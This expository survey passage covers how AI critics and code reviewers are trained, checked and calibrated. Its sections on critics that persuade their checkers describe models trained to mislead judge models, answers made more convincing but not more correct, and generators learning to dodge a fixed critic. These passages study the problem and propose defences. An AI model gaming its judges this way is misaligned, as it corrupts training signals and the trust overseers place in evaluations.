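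Shao and colleagues used the same check on the model that writes the proofs. When they asked it to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. They gave the proof's score a weight of 0.76 and the self-assessment (*score* × *meta*) a weight of 0.24. A worthless proof therefore earns a reward of 0.24 if the model reports the proof's real flaws, and nothing if it rates the proof correct.

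### Multiplied and separate rewards

Multiplying the terms means a critic gets no reward for a correct score supported only by false reasons, but it may also slow learning. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained critics to check whether an image matches its description. If the critic rejects an image, it also draws a box around the faulty region. A simple rule scores the box by how much it overlaps with the correct one.

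When the rewards for the verdict and the box are multiplied, the critic gets feedback on its boxes only when it correctly rejects an image, so a critic that approves almost everything would rarely get any. Zhang and colleagues found that treating the verdict and the box as separate tasks, each with its own reward, worked substantially better.

Separate rewards partly reopen the loophole, though, because the verdict task rewards a correct rejection whatever the reason. A developer could perhaps start with separate rewards and multiply them once the critic rejects flawed work reasonably often.

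### Labelling proofs without people

As the proof-writing model improves, its errors get subtler and mathematicians take longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling:

1. The critic writes *n* independent critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports flaws *m* times. The critique counts as valid if most of these checks confirm its findings.
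3. If at least *k* of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no critique reports a valid flaw, the proof gets a 1.
5. Shao and colleagues discard any other proof or send it to experts.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows what *k* does. Suppose a critique of a certain flawed proof finds the flaw 30% of the time and otherwise reports nothing, while a critique of a sound proof invents a flaw 20% of the time. Each check always confirms a real flaw but also accepts an invented one 30% of the time. With eight critiques, five checks for each, and independent errors, the results are:

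| | Flawed proof, *k* = 1 | Flawed proof, *k* = 2 | Sound proof, *k* = 1 | Sound proof, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled flawed | 94% | 74% | 23% | 3% |
| Discarded or sent to experts | 0% | 20% | 0% | 21% |
| Labelled sound | 6% | 6% | 77% | 77% |

Asking for a second valid critique removes most of the wrong "flawed" labels but leaves about a fifth of the proofs without an automatic label.

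The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model often repeats its mistakes, as Mahmud found with hardware reviews. If the five checks of a critique always agreed, 8% of sound proofs would be labeled "flawed" at *k* = 2, instead of 3%. A flaw that the critic never notices is worse, because the procedure always labels that proof sound and training then teaches the critic to approve it.

In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced all the human ones. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in their quality checks. The final model reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the labels were at least good enough to train a strong prover.

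### Checks that run something

A meta-verifier is still a model giving its opinion. When the work is a program, a developer can get better evidence by running it.

Jin and Chen built a filter that tests the critic's own proposed fix. When a model rejects a program and rewrites it, the filter runs both versions on the collection's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the task description. What happens next depends on the results:

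| Original program | Proposed fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Overturn the rejection, because the fix changed nothing |
| Passes | Fails | Overturn it, because the fix broke working code |
| Fails | Passes | Keep it |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the collection's own tests, and let the model judge again up to twice |

Critic C, from the opening example, claimed that `gcd` should return 0 when `b` is 0. Suppose it made the same claim about the corrected program. Every call ends with `b` at 0, so C's fix would return 0 for all inputs and fail almost any test. The filter would then overturn C's rejection without anyone having to judge the mathematical claim.

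On average across five models, the filter cut the share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The share of buggy programs accepted rose by at most 2.5 percentage points, mainly where the tests were shallow.

The method is probably less useful than these figures suggest. A developer who already has the collection's tests can run them on the original program and does not need a critic's verdict. The filter would be most useful when only the extra tests exist, and those can be wrong too. The correct programs were the collections' own reference solutions, so many of the remaining false rejections presumably come from extra tests that check for something the task did not require.

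*RLAC* (2025) trains a critic and a generator against each other, with rewards that depend on an external validator. The critic predicts the single most likely failure in the generator's output, such as a false statement in a biography or an input that will break a program. The validator then looks up the statement or runs the test. If the failure is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

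With this method, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies with a factual precision of 0.889. A method that checked every statement reached 0.867 and needed 5.7 times as many checks. On code, this method raised average benchmark scores from 50.8 to 53.2 for one starting model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another, slightly ahead of the alternatives.

The validator has to be reliable. When random answers replaced its results, biographies became slightly less accurate than before training (0.607 against 0.619).

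The critic in *RLAC* still raised many false alarms. Late in training, about 60% of the biographical statements it challenged were correct, and roughly the same share of its test cases exposed no error. The validator kept those false alarms from misleading the other model, but a person reading the criticisms directly would find most of them wrong. The critic also never receives a reward for reporting nothing. Every possible criticism of flawless work scores 0, so the critic cannot learn that silence would have been better.

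Simulated data can also be used to check criticisms of statistical models. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 Turbo criticise statistical models by writing short programs. Each program computes one number from a dataset, such as how much more radon levels vary in basements than on first floors. The method runs the program on the real data and on many datasets simulated from the statistical model. It accepts the criticism if the real number would be very unusual under the statistical model.

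If 3 of 1,000 simulated datasets give a number at least as large as the real dataset does, the *p*-value is 0.003, which looks convincing for a single criticism. But a critic that makes 24 independent false criticisms has a 71% chance of getting at least one past a threshold of 0.05. CriticAL therefore multiplies each *p*-value by the number of criticisms. With 24 criticisms, 0.003 becomes 0.072, which is above the threshold, so the criticism fails.

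In simulated cases where the statistical model was right, the false-alarm rate closely followed the chosen threshold. On real datasets, a language model used the surviving criticisms to revise expert-written models. The revised model was better by more than two standard errors in 82% of cases.

The method needs a model that can generate data, so it can't be used on most essays, proofs or programs. A small *p*-value shows only that a mismatch exists. The mismatch may be too small to matter if the dataset is large, and the critic's explanation of it may still be wrong.

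### Checks against human reasons

Many judgements, such as which of two answers to a writing request is better, cannot be checked by running code. For these, a developer can compare the critic's reasons with those that people gave.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested 19 models this way. In one example, people preferred the second of two sets of advertisements for a game called Tips and gave four reasons, including that the first set never named the game and exceeded the length limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second set, but o3 matched three of the human reasons, while o3-mini matched none and praised the emoji and labels instead.

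Wang and colleagues then trained a model with the verdict reward multiplied by a reward for matching human reasons. Agreement with those reasons rose from 25% to 37%, but it fell when they trained on verdicts alone.

Written human reasons are scarce, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained a model to extend them. They had 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with only a human verdict. From the critiques, one model learned to list the key points that a good critique of a given comparison should cover. A second model labels each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critic's text. With *m* matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect points, the critique scores

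*F*1 = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

A critique that covers three of four key points correctly scores 0.86 if it omits the fourth and 0.75 if it gets the fourth wrong. The critic's reward is 1 plus this score multiplied by a weight if its verdict is correct, and 0 if its verdict is wrong, regardless of the critique's quality.

A 12-billion-parameter Google model averaged 70.3% accuracy on seven benchmarks when trained with this method, and 67.4% when rewarded only for its verdict. When Li, Wang and colleagues removed only the key-point reward, the share of correct verdicts with an unreliable critique, as judged by GPT-5.5, rose from 17.1% to 25.8%.

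The formula counts only the listed points, so it is a weak check on invented flaws. A critique that covers all four points and adds three false ones still scores 1. A developer would need a separate check for everything the critic reports outside the list.

### Why a criticism can be easier to check than to find

All these checks assume that a criticism is easier to check than to find, since the checker only has to look where it points.

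*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *witness* for evidence that proves an error and that a checker can verify from a short extract. Examples include counterexamples, failing inputs and contradictions between two sentences. Someone who cannot verify a fifty-page proof may still be able to check one disputed step.

Requiring a witness, meaning an input and the wrong result it produces, also makes false alarms easier to dismiss. The checker can run that input and reject the criticism if nothing goes wrong, instead of having to rule out every possible failing input. The program might still fail on other inputs, but the critic has not shown that it does. Some true criticisms will go unrewarded under this rule because the critic cannot supply a witness.

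Marro and colleagues had eight models write 352 mathematics questions, answer one another's questions and criticise the answers. Other models judged each criticism, and people with advanced degrees spent about 90 hours settling the cases where these judges disagreed.

They then had each of the eight models decide all the disputes alone. The final ranking of the models barely changed (rank correlations of 0.98 to 1), even when the judge was GPT-3.5, by far the weakest at answering. This suggests that a weak checker can judge criticisms of much stronger models' work, at least in mathematics. But training depends on the individual decisions, and a fair number of those can be wrong without changing the ranking, because it averages over many disputes.

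### Criticisms that are hard to check

Claims that a paper omits something are harder to confirm than to refute. To confirm that a paper never corrects for a known bias, a checker has to read all of it, including any supplementary files. A single passage can refute the claim, but someone has to find it. In Kim and colleagues' study, AI reviewers often reported that something was missing when the paper contained it, and a checker that saw only the passage quoted in the criticism would have accepted the error.

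A critic could make a claim that something is missing easier to check by listing the places where it should appear. The checker would still have to trust that the list is complete.

Whether something is missing can also depend on the reader. Marro and colleagues allow a critic to object that nobody can verify an answer with reasonable effort because it skips steps or leaves terms undefined. An expert may find the skipped step obvious, so the same objection can be true for one checker and false for another.

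Sometimes the necessary context lies outside the work, as with the CERN paper, where the rater had to know what particle physicists normally publish.

Disputes over standards are even harder to resolve, because more information does not settle them. DeepSeek avoided one such dispute by stating in its instructions that a solution cannot just cite a paper and must also prove the cited result. A research mathematician would reject that rule for a journal article, but it gives the critic and the meta-verifier the same standard. Experts often disagree about whether a true criticism of a scientific paper matters. A written rule for such cases would make the labels more consistent without making them more correct.

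### Critics that persuade their checkers

Training rewards a critic for any criticism that its checker accepts, even a false one. Nobody seems to have measured how much critics exploit this, but models that write answers have exploited their checkers heavily.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models against judges that scored each answer. Only some of the judges reasoned before scoring. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the judges' training labels and served as the final standard.

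When the judges did not reason, the problem was easy to see because the scores they gave kept rising while the larger model's scores began to fall. With reasoning judges, both sets of scores rose, but Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that training had made them good at misleading judges. The answers also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. It preferred a small Llama model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

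This makes DeepSeek's 0.96 harder to interpret. Even if a second, stronger model had also graded the critiques highly, some of the criticisms could still be wrong in ways that language models miss.

Using several judges may not help either. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them for answers they themselves approved. Approval rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

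Zhou found a much better defence, which was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. A judge told to recompute the solution and compare still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, while one that had to commit first accepted 1.2%. The defence still worked when Zhou used these judgements as the training reward.

A critic's checker could do something similar by deciding whether the disputed step holds before it reads the critic's argument. In the made-up proof above, it would check whether every multiple of 8 is a multiple of 4, and the false criticism would fail. But a checker that works everything out itself gains less from the critic, so this method best suits short, local claims. Zhou also tested small models that had to answer without their usual reasoning, which kept their accuracy low, and models that are mostly right leave less room for this kind of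 deception.

Checks that run a test are harder to fool, because persuasive writing does not change the test's output. The box rule in Zhang and colleagues' image study has the same advantage. It trained critics about as well as a model that compared written explanations. For one critic, final accuracy was 67.1% with the box rule and 67.0% with the model.

When only a model can check the criticisms, the developer needs people to grade a fresh sample of them during training, including some known to be false. The checker probably also needs regular retraining, because a critic could learn to avoid the errors that a fixed checker usually catches. Something similar happened in *RLAC*'s code experiment, where 42.3% of a fixed critic's tests found real errors at first and 33.9% did two rounds later, because the model writing the code had learned to avoid the failures the critic usually looked for.

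### Flaws that the critic does not report

Checking the flaws a critic reports doesn't penalize it for leaving others out. DeepSeek's *score* term gives some protection against omissions, since a critic that overlooks every flaw usually gives the wrong score, but it gives none once the critic has found one serious flaw.

Suppose a proof has three fatal errors and the critic is certain of one. Reporting it with a score of 0 earns the full reward. If the critic adds a second criticism that is real with probability *q*, it expects

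*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0.5,

which is less than 1 unless *q* is 1. The critic does best to stop after the flaw it is sure of. For labelling proofs that is good enough, but an author who wants to repair the proof needs all three.

The incentive changes if the developer knows all three errors, perhaps from planting them, and multiplies the reward by the share of them that the critic reports. Reporting only the one certain flaw then earns 1/3. Adding the second criticism raises the reward to 2/3 if it is real and lowers it to 1/6 if it is false, so adding it increases the expected reward whenever *q*, the probability that it is real, is above 1/3.

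EnGRICH's formula also rewards coverage, because each missing key point lowers the score. The reward in Wang and colleagues' experiment does so by dividing by the number of human reasons. Neither accounts for flaws that people overlooked, so planted flaws and programs with known bugs remain useful for measuring misses, even when a checker verifies the reported flaws.

Sometimes a developer can estimate misses without knowing any of the flaws. If two answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare pairs of answers that had both survived criticism, and it judged 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) incompatible. The figure was 14% to 18% for pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5. The true number of misses is probably higher, since two wrong answers can agree.

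## Choosing which flaws to report

Rewarding a critic for coverage tends to make it report more possible flaws. It may find dozens in a large program, many of them doubtful or trivial, and a person has to read and check every one it reports.

OpenAI faced this problem with the code reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, wanted the reviewer to favour findings that maximise

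P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

### When a criticism is worth reporting

Let *P* be the chance that a criticism is right, *S* the cost it saves if it is, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the further cost of a false alarm. Saying nothing has a value of zero, so the critic should report a flaw when

*PS* − *V* − (1 − *P*)*F* > 0.

Collecting the terms in *P* gives *P*(*S* + *F*) > *V* + *F*, or

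*P* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

The verdict rewards described earlier set a similar threshold, but this one depends on costs to the reader. If a criticism takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10, the thresholds are:

| Time saved if the flaw is real | Report it if the chance that it is real is above |
|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 21% |
| 20 minutes | 50% |
| 6 minutes | 94% |
| 5 minutes or less | Never |

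Some true criticisms are not worth making. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

All three figures vary. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz described dismissing some of the reviewer's comments as wrong, then finding after an hour's work that the reviewer was right. If checking takes an hour, a flaw worth an hour is not worth reporting even when the critic is certain. Good evidence makes checking faster. If a failing input cuts the checking time from 5 minutes to 1, the threshold for the 6-minute flaw falls from 94% to 69%. *Code Review*, Anthropic's guide to its own reviewer, suggests requiring a reference to a specific line of source code for every claim about what the code does.

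How much trouble a report saves depends on what else would catch the flaw. A critic has little reason to report even a serious bug if the project's automatic tests will expose it in a minute.

The harm from a false alarm includes any damage done by a reader who believes it. A commenter on LWN (2026), a Linux news site, pointed out that a reviewer could catch half the bugs and still make the code worse if developers introduce twice as many bugs in response to its other comments. False alarms also make readers more likely to ignore the next true criticism. The formula calculates the value of each criticism separately, so it accounts for this effect only if *F* includes the future loss.

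### Calibrated confidence and severity

The rule works only if the critic's estimate of *P* is roughly right. A critic is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, about 80% of the criticisms it makes with 80% confidence should be correct.

Suppose a flaw would save 10 minutes, so the threshold is 75%. If a critic reports such flaws with 90% confidence and 90% of them are real, each report saves the reader 3 minutes on average. If only 60% are real, each report loses the reader 3 minutes on average.

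A developer can correct this by having people check a sample of criticisms. If only 60% of the criticisms given 90% confidence are correct, the developer can treat "90%" as 60%. But calibration alone is not enough. A critic that gives every criticism 70% confidence, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to decide which criticisms to leave out.

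The correction also depends on how common flaws are. At the error rates Farrag measured, a rejection is right about 65% of the time if 10% of programs are buggy and 88% of the time if 30% are. With the costs above, a rejection is worth reporting if catching the bug would save at least 13 minutes in the first case, or 7 minutes in the second. Farrag did not test whether a confidence threshold works in practice.

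Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers overstate their confidence. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of conference papers and found that most models reported higher confidence than people did, typically by 0.3 to 0.8 points on the conferences' scale. This included some models that gave papers lower scores than people did. The difference does not prove that the models were overconfident, because human reviewers may be too modest. The confidence ratings also applied to whole reviews rather than to individual flaws.

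A critic's estimates of severity also need to be calibrated. If it values a flaw at 60 minutes when the flaw is worth only 6, it will report the flaw once it is 21% confident, instead of waiting until it is 94% confident. Reporting the flaw at 30% confidence leaves the reader about 10 minutes worse off on average. Song's reviewers rated more than half of their false alarms major or critical, so overestimating severity is probably common.

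### How OpenAI trained and steered its reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall for higher precision because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. They trained the reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, two 2025 models. They do not describe the reward, and present the formula as an aim rather than something the reviewer calculates.

Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to all the files in a project's repository and let it run code. It then found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results further. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced software engineers rated the comments for correctness and importance. Trębacz said in the talk that even these engineers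 found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain.

But more context does not always help. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3 different kinds of surrounding code. Adding a third kind to the best pair reduced how often its comments led to the change a human reviewer had wanted, from 25.6% to 24.9%.

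Developers can instruct the Codex reviewer to "only output the most critical and certain breaking issues", to share as many issues as possible, or to do something in between. Stricter instructions raise precision and lower recall, much like moving the criterion in signal detection theory. GPT-5.1-Codex with repository access had higher precision and recall than GPT-5, so it was better at telling real problems from spurious ones.

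Instructions can also supply knowledge that the code does not contain. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of a change that renames an internal notification. The program still compiles, but other software that listens for the old name stops working. A short rule in the repository tells the reviewer to look for such changes. In OpenAI's tests, rules of this kind raised the share of required findings that the reviewer reported from 58.3% to 98%. Broad instructions easily produced noise. The tests included harmless changes that the reviewer was supposed to leave alone, but Srikanth does not report how often it did.

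### What a code change after a comment can show

Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The share was 46% for pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that Codex had written entirely, and 53% for those written by people. More than 80% of reactions to comments were positive.

These figures are evidence that many comments were useful, since developers rarely spend time on advice they think worthless. They are weaker evidence that the comments were true. A developer may make a harmless change because it is quicker than arguing, and developers often had Codex make the change. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 AI review comments and found that the best predictor of developers acting on a comment was whether it included a code suggestion they could apply directly on GitHub.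 Such a suggestion makes a comment easier to act on and may also make it clearer.

Inaction also doesn't show that a comment was wrong. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. Developers called the comment incorrect in 67 of them and said the code was deliberate in 112. In another 114, they had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved. These discussions may not be typical, because most unresolved comments received no reply.

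Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, checked how well developers' actions indicate whether a review comment is correct. Experts assessed 150 comments without seeing how the developers had responded, and judged that 60.7% identified real issues. Across 11 review tools, the experts' ratings correlated at 0.69 with the share of comments that developers acted on. Developers' actions are therefore a reasonable guide to which tools are more accurate, but labels based on them can easily be wrong for individual comments.

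A critic can learn even from noisy labels. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer comments that developers had acted on. Its F1 score was 6 to 9 points higher than when they trained it on swapped labels, and up to 3.3 points higher than before training. With stronger training on such labels, a critic might learn to suggest easy, harmless edits, because developers would often accept them.

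None of these figures counts the flaws the reviewer missed. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine review systems on 174 pull requests, each of which had introduced a known bug. Language models judged 78.0% of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but it found only 8.1% of the bugs. The best systems found about a third of all the bugs and just under half of the high-severity ones. The study did not test the Codex reviewer. In Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues' ranking of 15 tools, Codex came fifth for precision, at 66.1%, and outside the top five for recall, which fits OpenAI's stated priorities.

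The gap between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret. The reviewer may raise more false alarms about AI-written code, or people may care less about improving code they did not write. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on AI-written and human-written code. But the same model writes and reviews the AI-written code, and a flaw it misses in both roles would produce no comment, so it would not affect these percentages.

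A separate test gives some reason for concern. Trębacz and colleagues varied the reviewer's compute and measured how many previously confirmed issues it found again. The reviewer consistently found more of them in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its performance on Codex-written code fell faster as they reduced compute. This test is also limited, because it includes only issues that people had already confirmed.

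Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings incorrect. The actual share of incorrect findings could be higher, because engineers may ignore false alarms without marking them.

### Critics that people read and critics that train models

When a critic's output is used to train another model, nobody has to spend five minutes checking each criticism. Trębacz and colleagues therefore think it is acceptable for such a critic to be over-sensitive. The critic can also be given extra information about the task, so it has to guess less about what the developer intended.

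Missing a flaw is particularly costly in training. If one type of flaw regularly escapes the critic, the model being trained gets rewarded for it and may learn to produce more of it. Suppose half of a model's answers are flawed and it receives a reward for every answer that the critic does not flag:

| | Flawed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Share of rewarded answers that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
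| Moderate critic | 90% | 20% | 11% |
| Harsher critic | 97% | 40% | 5% |

The harsher critic withholds the reward from twice as many sound answers, but the answers it does reward are more likely to be sound. A person reading its criticisms would waste much more time on false alarms.

This works only if the false alarms are fairly random. Suppose instead that the critic flags 40% of short correct programs and 10% of longer correct programs that check every input, whether or not the task requires it. The short programs earn the reward 60% of the time and the longer ones 90%, so training favours needless checks.

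Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard against such a critic may become overly cautious or stylised, though they report no measurements of this. They train the reviewer that writes for people as a separate task, because using one critic for both purposes could make it bad at both.

False alarms do less harm when something filters them out before they affect the reward. In *RLAC*, an external validator rejected the critic's many wrong objections, so their main harm was the wasted checks.

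### Limits, severity labels and empty reviews

Few developers give readers a confidence estimate and a cost for every possible flaw. Most use simpler rules about what a review may contain.

A fixed limit on the number of criticisms is the crudest of these. It saves the reader time, but it stays the same however many flaws the work has. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4 had higher recall and no loss of precision when it could make more than five criticisms, which suggests that the lower limit had kept out many good ones.

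A limit also depends on the critic ranking its criticisms well. Phan and colleagues found that both human and AI reviewers nearly always put critical flaws before minor ones. Sun and colleagues' results with code were less reassuring. In one case, the human reviewer objected to a constant's name. DeepSeek-V3 listed the same problem, but ranked it second, below a suggestion to add a comment explaining the constant.

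Sun and colleagues tested several list lengths on 1,438 code changes. They gave each comment to another model, which revised the code, and counted a success if any comment on the list led to exactly the revision that the human reviewer's comment had prompted:

| What the model reported | Average number of comments | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the most important issue | 1.0 | 17.2% |
| All the issues it saw | 3.1 | 21.8% |
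| All issues, combining reviews with and without extra context | 7.2 | 28.0% |

They then removed comments that led to no change in the code, merged those that led to similar changes, and kept at most five. This cut the longest list from 7.2 comments to 3.1 while keeping nearly all the benefit. Filtering can therefore work much better than asking for a single criticism. But the success rate does not penalise false alarms, and a false criticism that prompts a change would pass the filter.

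Severity labels let a developer limit nitpicks without limiting serious criticisms. An example in Anthropic's guide allows at most five nitpicks per review, with a count of the rest in the summary. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, Codex posts only problems at its two highest priority levels on GitHub, though a project can raise other problems, such as typos in documentation, to one of those levels. Neither company reports how these rules affect precision or recall. The rules cannot help much if the critic labels its false alarms as serious, and rewarding a critic for comments that get posted would encourage it to exaggerate severity.

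A critic also needs a way to report that it found nothing serious, which CriticGPT's Force Sampling Beam Search did not allow. The format in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* allows an empty list of findings. It also puts an overall verdict, "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", after the findings, the order that worked better in Mahmud's test.

"No serious flaw found" is a safer conclusion than "correct". Under the reporting rule, a critic that sees a 20% chance of a 60-minute flaw should not mention it, so it can suspect several such flaws and still return an empty review. Anthropic's guide recommends opening with "No blocking issues" when a review contains only nitpicks, and its reviewer never approves a change. Trębacz and colleagues still worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee. Neither company has published a test of whether the wording changes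 how carefully people check the code themselves.

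## Whether critiques help people judge better

Choosing which flaws to report only matters if people make better decisions after reading the critique. Some studies count how many flaws people find with a critic's help, and others measure whether people like the critique or find it useful. A few test whether people's judgements become more accurate, which requires knowing the correct judgement of each work.

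A critique can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Suppose someone uses critic C from the opening example to review the corrected `gcd` function. They copy C's three objections into their report, praise the critique as thorough and reject a program that works. They reported more flaws and liked the critique, but it made their judgement worse.

### More flaws found in summaries

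To measure how many flaws people find, Saunders and colleagues gave contractors a summary and asked for every criticism they could think of. Some contractors also saw up to eight critiques by the model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was, and could copy any of them. The contractors who saw critiques found about 50% more criticisms, mostly minor ones, and edited only 15.3% of those they copied.

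The critiques also changed how contractors judged summaries written by the model. The contractors found at least one flaw in 78% of the summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody knew the right rating for these summaries, so the lower ratings may or may not have been more accurate.

The deliberately misleading summaries give better evidence, because their writers had described the hidden flaw in advance. Contractors found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without it. The writers also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 71% of those written with help and 73% of those written without it.

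Although that share stayed nearly constant, the number of invalid criticisms rose. Contractors wrote 0.96 valid criticisms per summary with help and 0.62 without. Combined with the shares above, this implies roughly 0.39 invalid criticisms per summary with help and 0.23 without. Because every misleading summary had a flaw, this test can't show how often a critique would turn someone against a good summary.

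### What contractors did with CriticGPT's comments

McAleese and colleagues had contractors review code starting from a critique that CriticGPT had written. The contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones.

Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who had written them. They had a description of a known bug in each program. For bugs that a person had originally caught, the results were:

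| Who wrote the critique | Comprehensiveness | False alarms and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Much higher | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

The contractors' main contribution was therefore to remove bad comments. They did not remove all of them, since critiques written with the AI critic's help had more false alarms and nitpicks than those that contractors wrote alone. McAleese and colleagues noticed that some contractors lacked the knowledge a task needed, such as how a particular Python library works. A contractor who didn't know the library would struggle to dismiss a false claim about it.

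This experiment measured the flaws that people reported and the quality of their critiques. Every program had a known bug, so the experiment did not test whether CriticGPT would lead people to reject working code.

### Answers already rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

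Some of this gap may come from real flaws that CriticGPT revealed, and some from contractors believing false criticisms. But the two groups of answers also differed from the start, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from a recheck without that filter.

The filter could matter a great deal. Suppose CriticGPT flagged half the answers, including all of the 6% that a second contractor would have marked down without help. Those answers would make up 12% of the flagged group before anyone read a critique. If CriticGPT flagged only a quarter, again including all of that 6%, the share would be 24%, and the filter alone would explain the whole gap.

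It is therefore unknown how much of the gap was due to persuasion. There is reason to suspect that some was, because most of the tasks did not involve code, CriticGPT's speciality, and the contractors had no description of a known flaw to check the critique against.

A better comparison would give some contractors the flagged answers without the critiques, which would remove the effect of the filter. Experts could then review the answers that contractors marked down only after reading a critique. The number of sound answers among them would directly measure persuasion.

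### When a critique narrows the search

A critic can also make people miss flaws by drawing their attention elsewhere. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues in small Java and Python programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers worked alone, with a review by GPT-4, or with a supposedly automatic review that named every planted issue.

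Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. Their final reviews listed 11.8 issues on average, compared with 7.7 when they worked alone, but the median share of planted issues they found was 50% in both cases. The extra issues were mostly minor, such as a suggestion to add comments to code that was already clear. GPT-4 missed that one program converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

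GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers added very little. If they had kept everything GPT-4 found and also caught half of the rest, they would have reached about 71%. Instead, they concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had commented on. Reviews written with its help covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for reviews written without it.

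The help did not save time either. Reviews took 56 minutes on average with GPT-4's help and 42 without, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even the complete review saved no time, because the developers still had to read and check each comment.

GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably find more of the planted issues. The change in the developers' behaviour may last longer. The table shows what it costs with a weak and a strong critic, for a reader who finds half of all flaws alone:

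| What the reader does | Critic reports 42% of flaws | Critic reports 80% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Works without the critic | 50% found | 50% found |
| Confirms the critic's findings and stops | 42% found | 80% found |
| Also searches as hard as before | 71% found | 90% found |

A reader who relies entirely on the weak critic does worse than one with no critic. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the automatic review only after they have finished their own.

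### AI reviews at AAAI-26

The largest deployment was at AAAI-26, where 22,977 papers each received one AI review, without scores or recommendations, alongside at least two human ones. Biswas and colleagues evaluated it mostly by asking people what they thought of the reviews. They invited authors and programme committee members to rate their agreement with statements about each review on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses.

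On average, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 points higher for raising points they had not considered. They rated the AI reviews 0.38 points worse for overemphasising minor issues and 0.22 points worse for containing technical errors.

These results come from people who chose to respond, and those with strong feelings for or against AI reviewing were probably more likely to do so. Only 2,009 responses concerned AI reviews, fewer than one for every eleven papers.

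The mix of raters also differed, with authors supplying 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors tend to dislike reviews that recommend rejection, and only the human reviews could contain such a recommendation. The larger share of authors may therefore have made the human reviews look worse. Committee members also preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, but by smaller margins.

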